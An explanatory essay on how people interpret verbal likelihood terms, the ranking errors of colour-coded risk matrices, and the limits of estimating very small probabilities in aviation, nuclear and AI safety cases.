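Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, report that one contributor to the climate panel's reports disagreed, saying that policymakers understood the official terms and had raised no serious objection. Kent's colleagues had raised no objection to "serious possibility" either. A lack of objections is weak evidence that people understand a word alike, because those who attach different numbers to it have no reason to complain until somebody asks them for the numbers.

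Training doesn't seem to carry over well to new subjects, so risk managers' training may not make them more consistent than the public. Weather forecasters use probabilities every day, but Wintle and colleagues cite research in which forecasters varied as much as other people when converting words into numbers in an unfamiliar context. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986), forecasters who judged medical statements gave words such as "possible" higher numbers when the condition was more common to begin with. A company that assesses fires, fraud and software failures on one worded scale asks its staff to ignore such differences in how common events are.

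Changing the definitions to suit readers might work better. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built vocabularies from the meanings people already give the words. For the climate terms, they set the boundaries using American answers and tested them on Australian and British ones. About 40% of readings matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones. They also studied the terms used by American and British intelligence, with a small group of Canadian analysts and a second group from Britain. They concluded that analysts' own meanings did not match the official ones. Wintle and colleagues found a better match in their larger sample of the public.

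This remedy has a serious drawback for risk thresholds. People read "very unlikely" loosely, so a definition that fits their usage has to cover a wide range, and some of the improvement comes simply from that extra width. A popular definition of "very unlikely" that reaches 15% or 20% doesn't help a regulator who wants to prohibit risks above 1%.

Existing vocabularies also have few words for the low probabilities that matter most. For anything below 5%, ICD 203 has only "almost no chance", and the British PHIA yardstick has only "remote chance". New words for smaller probabilities would need evidence that people understand them, and the evidence from medicine is discouraging. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, pooled studies in which people put numbers on such words, and found that on average they took "rare" to mean a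 10% risk. European guidance on medicine leaflets uses "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, so the average estimate was at least 100 times too high.

People also disagree most about low-likelihood words. Wintle and colleagues found that the standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but 13 for "likely" and "very likely". They suggest that people get less practice with unlikely events because people more readily notice things that happen than things that don't.

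Printing the numbers next to the word every time works best. The order may matter. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the possible range, or beyond it, as they did with "unlikely" alone, but not with "20% chance (unlikely)". An organisation that wants to keep using likelihood words should therefore probably put the number first.

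Staff may at first resist putting numbers beside likelihood words. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which reports used phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts worried that the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them, and the manager who ran the trial reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements. The analysts' worry was reasonable, because a shared meaning doesn't make an estimate accurate. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's intuitive numerical probabilities are often overconfident.

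Anyone who adopts this remedy mostly accepts the critics' argument against purely worded scales, because an official can then use the range to apply the limit and ignore the word.

### When the outcome changes the meaning

A risk matrix requires an assessor to judge likelihood and severity separately, but severity affects how people understand likelihood words.

*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using phrases such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. At first, people gave lower numbers for more serious conditions, probably because they assumed serious conditions are rarer. After Weber and Hilton told them that all the conditions were equally common, the numbers rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions.

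*Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) offers a plausible reason why people read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse: they may think the speaker is being tactful. The study asked 810 French adults to imagine a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop insomnia, or deafness, within the year. The two conditions are about equally common in France, and the final sample included only people who thought deafness was no better news than insomnia. On average, the probability that best fitted "possibly" was 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. When asked why the doctor had used the word, 60% thought the doctor was breaking bad news tactfully in the case of deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was simply unsure in both cases, the average probabilities were nearly the same, at 57% for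 insomnia and 56% for deafness.

This explanation fits the workplace quite well. A contractor who tells a client that the dam "possibly" has a crack may be unsure, or may have seen the crack but want to keep the contract. If politeness is the main cause, the severity effect should be weaker in formal reports with defined terms than in conversation.

By contrast, Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, found that the severity of an event affects how people choose and interpret likelihood words. They gave each of 152 science students at Boston University one of four questionnaires. Some students played a television forecaster and chose a word for a 10% chance of either a devastating hurricane or a few snow flurries. Those describing the hurricane tended to choose words that implied a higher likelihood. Other students heard that one of these events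 was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a probability range. Their most common choice was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the likelihood of serious events and listeners correct for it. A fixed vocabulary stops the exaggeration, but if listeners keep correcting, they will underestimate the worst risks.

Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, disputed the result because the students may have thought a hurricane was less likely than snow before they heard the forecast. In experiments that varied how bad an outcome was without changing how common it seemed, people again gave higher numbers to the same words when the outcome was worse.

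These results probably mean that severity raises the number people attach to a word, while the assumption that disasters are rare lowers it. Either influence can be stronger in a particular case, so a regulator can't remove the bias with a standard correction. The effect was small in the French experiment, at 8 percentage points, but people's readings there were near the middle of the probability range. At that level, the effect would rarely matter on a scale whose bands rise fivefold or tenfold, but a shift of even a few points would be enormous for a word that is supposed to mean 0.5%.

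The Boston experiment's finding about speakers is the bigger worry for a risk matrix. Suppose the dam's engineers rate its failure "possible" instead of "unlikely" because they are thinking of 20,000 deaths. The matrix then counts those deaths twice, once in the likelihood and once in the severity. If each likelihood level is five times the one below, as in the British risk register, moving up a level raises the expected harm as much as counting every death five times. A regulator who wants that extra caution about disasters can put it openly into the limit, as a steep F-N line does.

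Numbers don't remove these influences entirely. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which people learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta described the chance in stronger words than those who thought it was Honolulu, and later remembered a higher figure. Context can therefore change how large 30% feels, but not whether it is above a limit of 20%, which is the only comparison a numerical threshold requires.

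### Severity words, and an experiment on thresholds

None of these experiments asked people what "severe" or "catastrophic" means. People probably disagree about these words too, since official definitions differ so much. In the US military standard, a single death is enough for "catastrophic", while in American aviation guidance the term refers to two or more. In the British risk register, the highest band for deaths starts above 1,000. An engineer moving between these fields could misjudge the intended death toll by a factor of a thousand. Putting numbers beside the words would solve this for deaths and money, but not for harms with no agreed unit.

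An experiment that tested thresholds directly would have to pair assessors with decision-makers. Researchers could give each assessor evidence on a hazard and ask for a private estimate of its probability. The assessor would then report to a partner in words alone, in words with a table of definitions, in a range followed by a word, or in a single number. The partner would apply a limit of 1% a year, set by the researchers and stated in the same form as the report. Researchers would measure how often the partner's verdict matched the one implied by the assessor's private estimate. The hazards should include probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000, which existing experiments have rarely tested, and each probability should be paired with both one death and a thousand deaths. A second version could keep the likelihoods numerical and vary only how assessors report severity.

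Likelihood words would probably work well for hazards a hundred times above or below the limit and badly for those within a factor of three of it. If most real decisions involved hazards far from the limit, the case for using words would be much stronger than the reading experiments suggest.

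## What is lost when estimates are sorted into categories

Printing a range beside every likelihood word lets an organisation's staff agree on what "unlikely" means, but sorting estimates into categories still loses information because every hazard in a category gets the same label. A risk matrix loses more by sorting likelihood and severity separately and then grouping the cells into a few ratings, usually coloured green, yellow and red. Even if assessors put every hazard in the right cell, the colours can rank some hazards in the wrong order. Defenders of matrices reply that the errors are rare or easy to reduce, or that numbers would be no better.

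### Cox's three conditions

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined when the colours of a matrix agree with expected harm. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that explains his proofs, measures both axes from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainty for likelihood and the worst possible loss for severity. Cox sets three conditions:

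- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a greater expected harm than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a hazard whose likelihood and severity both rise gradually can't jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Consistent colouring: hazards with the same expected harm have the same colour. No matrix can fully achieve this, because lines of equal harm slope downwards while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore enforces it only for red and green.

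Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The table shows it, with the range of expected harm in each cell.

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 1/3 | Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Severity 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 to 1 | Green (0–0.33) | Yellow (0.22–0.67) | Red (0.44–1) |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Green (0–0.22) | Yellow (0.11–0.44) | Yellow (0.22–0.67) |
| 0 to 1/3 | Green (0–0.11) | Green (0–0.22) | Green (0–0.33) |

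The ranges explain most of the layout. Every cell in the left column or the bottom row includes hazards with almost no expected harm, because either likelihood or severity can be close to zero. A red cell there would contain smaller risks than some in the green corner. Expected harm in these cells never reaches 0.44, where red begins, so consistent colouring makes them all green.

The top middle cell can't be red either, because it shares an edge with a green cell. A line of equal harm slopes down through that edge, so some hazards in the green cell are worse than some in the top middle cell. For example, a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 0.32 give an expected harm of 0.32 in the green cell, while a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.35 give 0.245 in the top middle cell.

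In a four-by-four matrix, the left column and bottom row are again green, the four cells at the top right are red, and the other five are yellow. A two-by-two matrix can't meet the conditions because a line through its centre passes directly from the lowest cell to the highest.

Even the permitted layout ranks some hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the worst possible loss is £90 million. A hazard with a 95% chance of costing £29 million has an expected loss of £27.6 million and is rated green. A hazard with a 35% chance of costing £31.5 million is rated yellow, which is more serious, although its expected loss is only £11 million.

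Colour alone guarantees the right order only when one hazard is red and the other is green. If hazards spread evenly over the three-by-three matrix, that happens for 12% of pairs (2 × 1/9 × 5/9). Cox suggests that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of pairs. The colours also put many other pairs in the right order, but a user can't tell which ones.

### Worse than tossing a coin

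Cox also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be less likely. His example uses two categories on each axis, divided at 0.5. A hazard is high risk if both quantities are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Every hazard lies on the line:

$$p = 0.75 - s$$

Its expected harm is therefore s(0.75 − s), which is greatest when likelihood and severity are both 0.375.

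| Rating | Severity | Likelihood | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0–0.25 | 0.5–0.75 | 0–0.125 |
| Low | 0.25–0.5 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.125–0.141 |
| Medium | 0.5–0.75 | 0–0.25 | 0–0.125 |

Every hazard rated low is at least as harmful as every hazard rated medium. If the hazards are spread evenly along the line, a third are rated low and two-thirds medium. Two hazards picked at random then have different ratings 4/9 of the time, and the matrix always puts those pairs in the wrong order. If the user tosses a coin for the other 5/9 of pairs, she is right about 28% of the time overall, compared with half the time if she ignored the matrix and tossed a coin for every pair.

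The ranking reverses when the hazards are negatively correlated and their line passes below the point where the four cells meet. The low cell then contains the middle of the line, where the product of p and s is greatest. If the line is instead p = 1.25 − s, which passes above that point, all the hazards are medium or high, and every high one is at least as harmful as every medium one. An organisation with negatively correlated hazards therefore needs to know where they lie relative to its category boundaries.

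### Scores and boundaries

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells a simpler example of Cox's, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, an older edition of the US military standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating. But an assessor would probably call an ounce "negligible" and ten pounds "marginal" or "critical", so the first leak would be rated a medium risk and the second a high risk, even though the first loses more fuel.

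The error arises because the top frequency category has no upper limit, so an 840-fold difference in frequency doesn't change the frequency rating, while a 160-fold difference in size still changes the severity rating. An assessor could avoid the problem by rating a week of leaking as one event. The matrix might still be right if ten pounds of fuel in one place could catch fire and an ounce could not, but then the expected harm would depend on the fire, and the assessor should rate the fire.

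Small differences near a boundary can also change how much development work is required. Krisper gives the example of ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicles, in which assessors rank how often drivers meet a hazardous situation. One rank is for situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next is for those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that occurs six times a year could arguably have either rank. In a borderline case, choosing the lower rank can reduce the required safety level enough to halve the development effort.

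Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied how such choices affect rankings in the oil and gas industry. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 30 distinct examples that promoted and demonstrated risk matrices, according to a summary of their paper, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (JPT, 2014). Most had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Five of the 30 gave the worst hazards the lowest scores, while the rest gave them the highest.

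Whether 1 or 5 stands for the worst level on a five-level scale should make no difference, but it can reverse the ranking when assessors multiply the scores. Suppose 5 is the worst level, hazard A is at level 3 for both likelihood and severity, and hazard B is at level 1 for likelihood and level 5 for severity. The products are 9 and 5, so A ranks first. If 1 is the worst level instead, A still scores 9 and B scores 5 × 1 = 5, but a lower score now means a greater risk, so B ranks first. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from Bratvold in which reversing the scale changed the order of "severe losses" and a blowout. Adding the levels avoids this problem, because reversing the scale then reverses the order of the totals and leaves the ranking of the hazards unchanged.

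Thomas and his co-authors also varied the width of the categories and found that a small change could alter the ranking of the risks. Suppose the lowest likelihood category ends at 1%, the lowest severity category ends at $100,000, and the upper limit of each later category is a fixed multiple of the one before.

| Hazard | Expected loss | Levels with fivefold categories | Product | Levels with fourfold categories | Product |
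|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of losing $450,000 | $90,000 | 3 and 2 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 12 |
| 3% chance of losing $5 million | $150,000 | 2 and 4 | 8 | 2 and 4 | 8 |

Only the fivefold categories rank the hazards correctly. Adding the levels doesn't help here, since the sums are 5 and 6 with fivefold categories but 7 and 6 with fourfold ones. Designers rarely have a principled reason for choosing one width over the other. Weights can be just as arbitrary. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes a US Army matrix that weights severity at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4, with no reason given.

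Colour ratings can also lead managers to spend money on the wrong hazards. Suppose a manager can afford only one of two improvements, each of which makes a different accident less likely. Either accident would kill 100 people. The first improvement reduces the chance of an accident from 5.5% to 4.5%, and the second from 24% to 6%. Only the first changes the likelihood level on the British risk register's scale, but it reduces expected deaths by one, compared with 18 for the second.

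The Winton Centre, a research centre on risk communication at Cambridge, found that people prefer improvements that move a risk into a differently coloured cell of a risk matrix. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. In another of its studies, members of the public used a matrix to decide which of two risks was numerically worse, and got only 7 of 18 comparisons right.

### Infections from blood transfusions

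Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on real hazards. They chose 12 infections that a blood transfusion might transmit and took their frequencies mainly from Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996. They judged each infection's severity using criteria from Britain's National Health Service and scored it from 10 to 100,000. Because the data covered a wide range, they used logarithmic scales on both axes.

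| Infection | Severity score | Frequency | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | Medium |
| Cytomegalovirus | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | Medium |
| TT virus | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | Low |
| HIV | 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | Low |
| Hepatitis C | 1,000 | 0.000004 | 0.004 | Low |
| Bacterial contamination | 100 | 0.000026 | 0.003 | Low |

The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the data had the pattern that Cox warned about. But the matrix did not put any of the real hazards in the wrong order, since both medium-risk infections had a higher product of frequency and severity than all ten low-risk ones. The main fault was that the low category covered products from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. The matrix distinguished 20 of the 66 pairs and left the other 46 tied.

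Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by adding four artificial hazards, which they generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with products of 0.21 and 0.5, came out as medium risks, while the TT virus, with a product of 3, came out as low. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions.

This is fairly reassuring about the reversal, but the correct ranking depends on severity scores that the researchers chose. Multiplied by frequency, those scores make Epstein-Barr virus, which most donors carried, 900 times as great a risk as HIV. If the researchers had scored HIV as 900 times more severe, the two risks would have been equal, and putting them in different categories would have been an error. The frequencies also measure how common an infection was among donors, not how many patients it harmed. The study therefore shows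 how well a matrix agrees with one set of numbers, but not whether hospitals that used it would have made worse decisions.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

A stronger test compares both the original numbers and the categories with what later happened. Friedman, Baker and colleagues did this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 geopolitical forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They covered 380 questions, including whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date and whether China's economy would grow faster than a certain rate.

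Participants gave whole percentages from 0 to 100, which allowed 101 different answers. Friedman and colleagues sorted these answers into seven categories, then three, then two. The seven categories resembled the official likelihood terms used in American intelligence, the three resembled low, moderate and high confidence, and the two imitated phrases such as "we assess", which suggest only that a statement is probably true.

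Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme estimates, short time horizons or the method of scoring. Rounding could have improved the forecasts if people had been overconfident. For example, if someone says 97% for events that happen 85% of the time, rounding to 93%, the midpoint of the highest of seven equal categories, brings the estimate closer to the truth.

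A calculation shows roughly how large the loss should be for an ideal forecaster. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is:

$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability. The table assumes that the forecaster's probabilities are all correct and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each is rounded to the midpoint of its category.

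| Number of equal categories | Average penalty | Increase in the average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0017 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |

With seven categories the average loss is small, but it is much larger for unlikely events. A forecaster who correctly puts an event at 1% would have to report 7%, the midpoint of the lowest category, and her expected score would be 38% worse. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum asked the researchers about their results and reports Friedman's comment that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

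Friedman and colleagues found that many kinds of people could make useful fine distinctions, and that this ability did not depend on education, numeracy or thinking style. Mellers, a co-author, told the museum that rounding discarded the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". A forecaster who can't tell 60% from 70% loses little if both become "likely", so an organisation that requires everyone to use the same coarse scale loses the most information from its best assessors.

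### Screening and discussion

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that critics expect too much of a matrix. Risk managers use it to start a discussion and find the hazards that need attention, so it hardly matters whether a hazard ranks third or fourth. They should use other tools, such as cost-benefit analysis, to decide how to spend money. In a later reply, Talbot points out that Cox asked for caution in using matrices and did not reject them altogether.

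Talbot gives an example of a useful discussion. A team first rates a worker slipping on water from a leaking kitchen pipe as "unlikely". They then check past incident reports, find more than seven such accidents in ten years, and change the rating to "possible". The discussion helped because the team checked the records. They could have had the same discussion about a number, and would have ended up with a rate of at least 0.7 a year.

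Screening fails if dangerous hazards end up in the lowest category, as they do in Cox's example of negative correlation. A company that dropped the third of its hazards rated low-risk would ignore 48% of the total expected harm. Screening worked much better in the transfusion data. An organisation can check its screening by numerically estimating the expected harm of a random sample of the hazards it rated low.

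Talbot's further claim that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards is too pessimistic about numbers. Suppose two estimates of expected harm have independent errors, and about two-thirds of such estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth. If one hazard is ten times worse than the other, the estimates will rank them correctly about 93% of the time. If it is only twice as bad, they will do so 67% of the time. Rough numbers are unreliable for close comparisons but quite good for finding the hazards that stand out, which is what Talbot wants from a matrix.

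### Logarithmic bands

Vatanpour and colleagues report that Levine, another critic of risk matrices, proposed logarithmic axes to represent large ranges. Some organisations already use them. An example in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* has a likelihood band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year and a severity band from 1 to 10 deaths.

Logarithmic bands remove much of the error that Cox described. If every band on both axes spans a factor of r, and the rating is the sum of the two levels, two hazards can be ranked in the wrong order only if their ratings differ by one step, and the lower-rated hazard is then at most r times worse. Cox's example has no such limit, because some medium-risk hazards have almost no expected harm and still outrank the worst hazards on the line.

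If each band covered a fivefold range, the two fuel leaks would be four or five levels apart in frequency and three or four apart in severity. The small leak would either tie with the large one or rank above it.

This guarantee holds only if every band has an upper and a lower limit, so it doesn't apply to the outer cells of the British register. When the bands have both limits, designers also don't have to follow Cox's rule that the bottom row must be green, because a cell in that row no longer includes risks close to zero. They still need a diagonal of yellow cells between red and green to satisfy weak consistency. Betweenness requires two diagonals, because with only one a hazard can pass from green to red through a corner.

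How much the remaining rounding matters depends on the quality of the original estimates. If σ is the typical error of an estimate on a logarithmic scale, and an assessor uses the geometric midpoint of a band on each axis, the total error is approximately:

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{(\ln r)^2}{6}}$$

The table converts this back into factors, assuming that the true values are spread evenly within each band and that the errors are independent.

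| Typical error of the original estimate | After fivefold bands | After tenfold bands |
|---|---|---|
| None | A factor of 1.9 | A factor of 2.6 |
| A factor of 3 | A factor of 3.6 | A factor of 4.2 |
| A factor of 10 | A factor of 11 | A factor of 12 |

The strongest defence of categories is that someone whose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten loses very little by using well-designed bands. But an engineer with a long record of accident data loses much more, and has no good reason to replace a more accurate estimate with a band.

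### The spread of real hazards

Cox's low figure for correct comparisons depends on how hazards are distributed over the matrix. Real hazards can differ far more than hazards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and large differences are easier to detect with a matrix. In the transfusion data, the largest product was about 35,000 times the smallest. Such differences somewhat weaken the claim that matrices can compare hardly any pairs of hazards.

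It works less well against negative correlation. Vatanpour and colleagues expect that pattern to be common, because organisations have already worked to make the most serious accidents rare. Their data had the pattern that Cox described, and only the position of the infections on the matrix prevented a reversal.

Assessors also use matrices unevenly. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith et al., 2009) examined matrices from industry and found evidence that people put too many likelihoods near the middle of the scale and systematically rate consequences too high. This makes ties more common. Two random hazards share a cell 4% of the time if assessors spread hazards evenly over a five-by-five matrix, and 11% of the time if they spread them evenly over only the middle nine cells.

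### Which numbers would people use instead?

Wall says matrices are often defended on the grounds that the information needed for a numerical analysis is scarce or doesn't exist. He replies that experts are more useful for building a model than for choosing a cell in a matrix. In his example of earthquake damage, geologists supply the average number of earthquakes a year and the distribution of their sizes. Engineers and insurers estimate the damage from an earthquake of each size, and a computer simulates 20 years of costs many times over. Each expert answers a question about their own field, and nobody has to judge directly whether the total cost is "serious" or "catastrophic".

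But Wall's example depends on geological records and a well-understood chain of causes. A hospital manager with one afternoon to estimate the risks of 200 hazards would probably write down guesses. The fair comparison is between those guesses and the categories she would have chosen in the same time.

The forecasting study shows that an organisation shouldn't round people's numerical estimates before using them, unless it has evidence that those people are overconfident in a way that rounding would correct. But Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers that people had already given. They did not ask a separate group to choose categories directly, and people might think differently when they don't have to give a percentage. Each participant had also made at least 25 forecasts in a year, which is more practice than most people who fill in a risk matrix ever get.

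There is little evidence in favour of the matrix either. Cox found little research that rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and Thomas and his co-authors found no published scientific study showing that they do. It remains unclear whether ordinary staff, in the time they have, prevent more harm with categories or with numbers.

### A field comparison

Hospitals would be a good place to find out, because they have many hazards and record many injuries. Researchers could randomly assign a large number of hospitals to three groups. Staff in the first group would use their existing matrix, those in the second would use logarithmic bands with closed ends, and those in the third would give a number and a range for each hazard. All three groups would get the same training time, assessment hours and safety budget per patient.

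The main result should be the total harm to patients over the next few years, weighted by a severity scale fixed at the start. Researchers shouldn't judge each list by whether its top hazards caused the most injuries, because a hospital that spent its money well would have made those hazards safer. They could test the rankings separately on hazards that received no new funding.

The trial would have to be large. If one method prevented 10% more injuries than another, the trial would need to record about 1,500 injuries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if injury rates varied much between hospitals. Researchers could also ask staff who use the matrix to write down a private numerical estimate after choosing each cell. Comparing the estimate with the cell's rating would show whether staff had useful information that the rating left out.

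If all three groups had similar results, managers could reasonably choose the quickest method for everyday hazards such as falls and medication errors. If the group with closed logarithmic bands matched the group with numbers and both did better than the group with ordinary matrices, the problem would be the design of those matrices rather than the use of categories. Such a trial couldn't compare the methods for disasters too rare to occur while it ran.

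## Whether very small probabilities can be estimated

A hospital can check its estimates of falls and medication errors against its own records. Nobody can do the same for the gravest harms, because the limits on them, such as aviation's one in a billion per flight hour, are usually too low for any record to confirm. Critics of numerical thresholds argue that such a limit depends on a probability nobody can know. Defenders reply that analysts can calculate that probability from larger, measurable ones, and that a regulator who has to decide anyway is better off with a rough number than with none.

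### How long a test would take

Suppose a flight computer fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). If it does run that long, an engineer can reject, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate she can't reject is:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

| Limit per hour | Hours needed without a failure | One computer running all the time | 1,000 computers |
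|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | About a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates this low for software that lives depend on. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayes' theorem to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an engineer has no idea of the failure rate before testing and treats all rates as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, her probability that the next t hours will also be failure-free is T/(T + t). If a computer has run for 1,000 hours without failing, she therefore gives it an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. She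 can be much more confident only if she had good reasons before the test began, such as a simple design or long experience with a similar design.

Airlines accumulate hours faster than laboratories do. Even so, a fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 100 years without a failure to confirm the limit for one failure condition. The limit for all of an aircraft's systems together is 100 times higher, at one in 10 million per flight hour, and the same fleet could confirm it after one year without a failure. Accident records can therefore test the overall limit but not the limit for each failure condition. The records also become available only after the regulator has certified the aircraft, and some of the evidence has to be collected again after a major software update.

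### Building small numbers from larger ones

Engineers calculate probabilities that are too small to measure by testing. In a fault tree, an analyst starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). In an event tree, the analyst starts with one fault and follows each way it could develop, depending on which safety systems work.

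The advantage is that the smaller failures are common enough to test. If a reactor's pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers can confirm that rate with about 3,000 demands and no failures. Three independent pumps would then fail together once in a billion demands, a rate that would take 3 billion demands to confirm directly.

Shared causes of failure can make this calculation far too low. If 5% of a pump's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a bad batch of lubricant, the chance of losing cooling is at least 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. That is 50,000 times the original figure, and adding a fourth pump would barely change it. To justify the original figure of one in a billion, engineers would have to show that fewer than one pump failure in a million has a shared cause. No test of the pumps could show that, so the estimate still depends on a number nobody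 can verify.

Software failures can also be dependent. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million test cases on each of 27 programs written separately to the same specification. Several programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because the programmers had found the same parts of the task difficult. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

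Touzet and colleagues also looked at five other fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements that must hold regardless of the probabilities. For example, the FAA bans designs in which a single failure causes a catastrophe, and an inspector can check this from the design without estimating anything. Nobody can yet offer similar guarantees for advanced AI systems, whose developers train them on data and can't fully explain how they work. Fault trees are also hard to apply to these systems. Jackson and colleagues note that the method assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is reasonable for a pump but not for a language model that people can use for almost anything.

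### When the calculation itself is wrong

A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this point in a formula. In the version below, r is the probability that a safety report gives, f is the chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and d is the chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability p is:

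$$p = (1 - f)\,r + f\,d$$

The report gives only r, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose r is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall probability, making it about 1,000 times r. The effect of these two assumptions depends heavily on the size of r.

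| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in a million |

The last row is a real case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 1 in 10^40 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. The paper makes the same objection as Ord and colleagues, that the chance of a mistake in the estimate is far greater than the estimate itself.

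As evidence of how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions, which suggests that journals would withdraw between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

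Their most relevant example is an earlier American collider. Some physicists had worried that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One estimate in the safety report put the chance below 2 in a billion a year, based on how often similar collisions occur in space. The estimate took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed, because a planet destroyed by such collisions would have no observers left.

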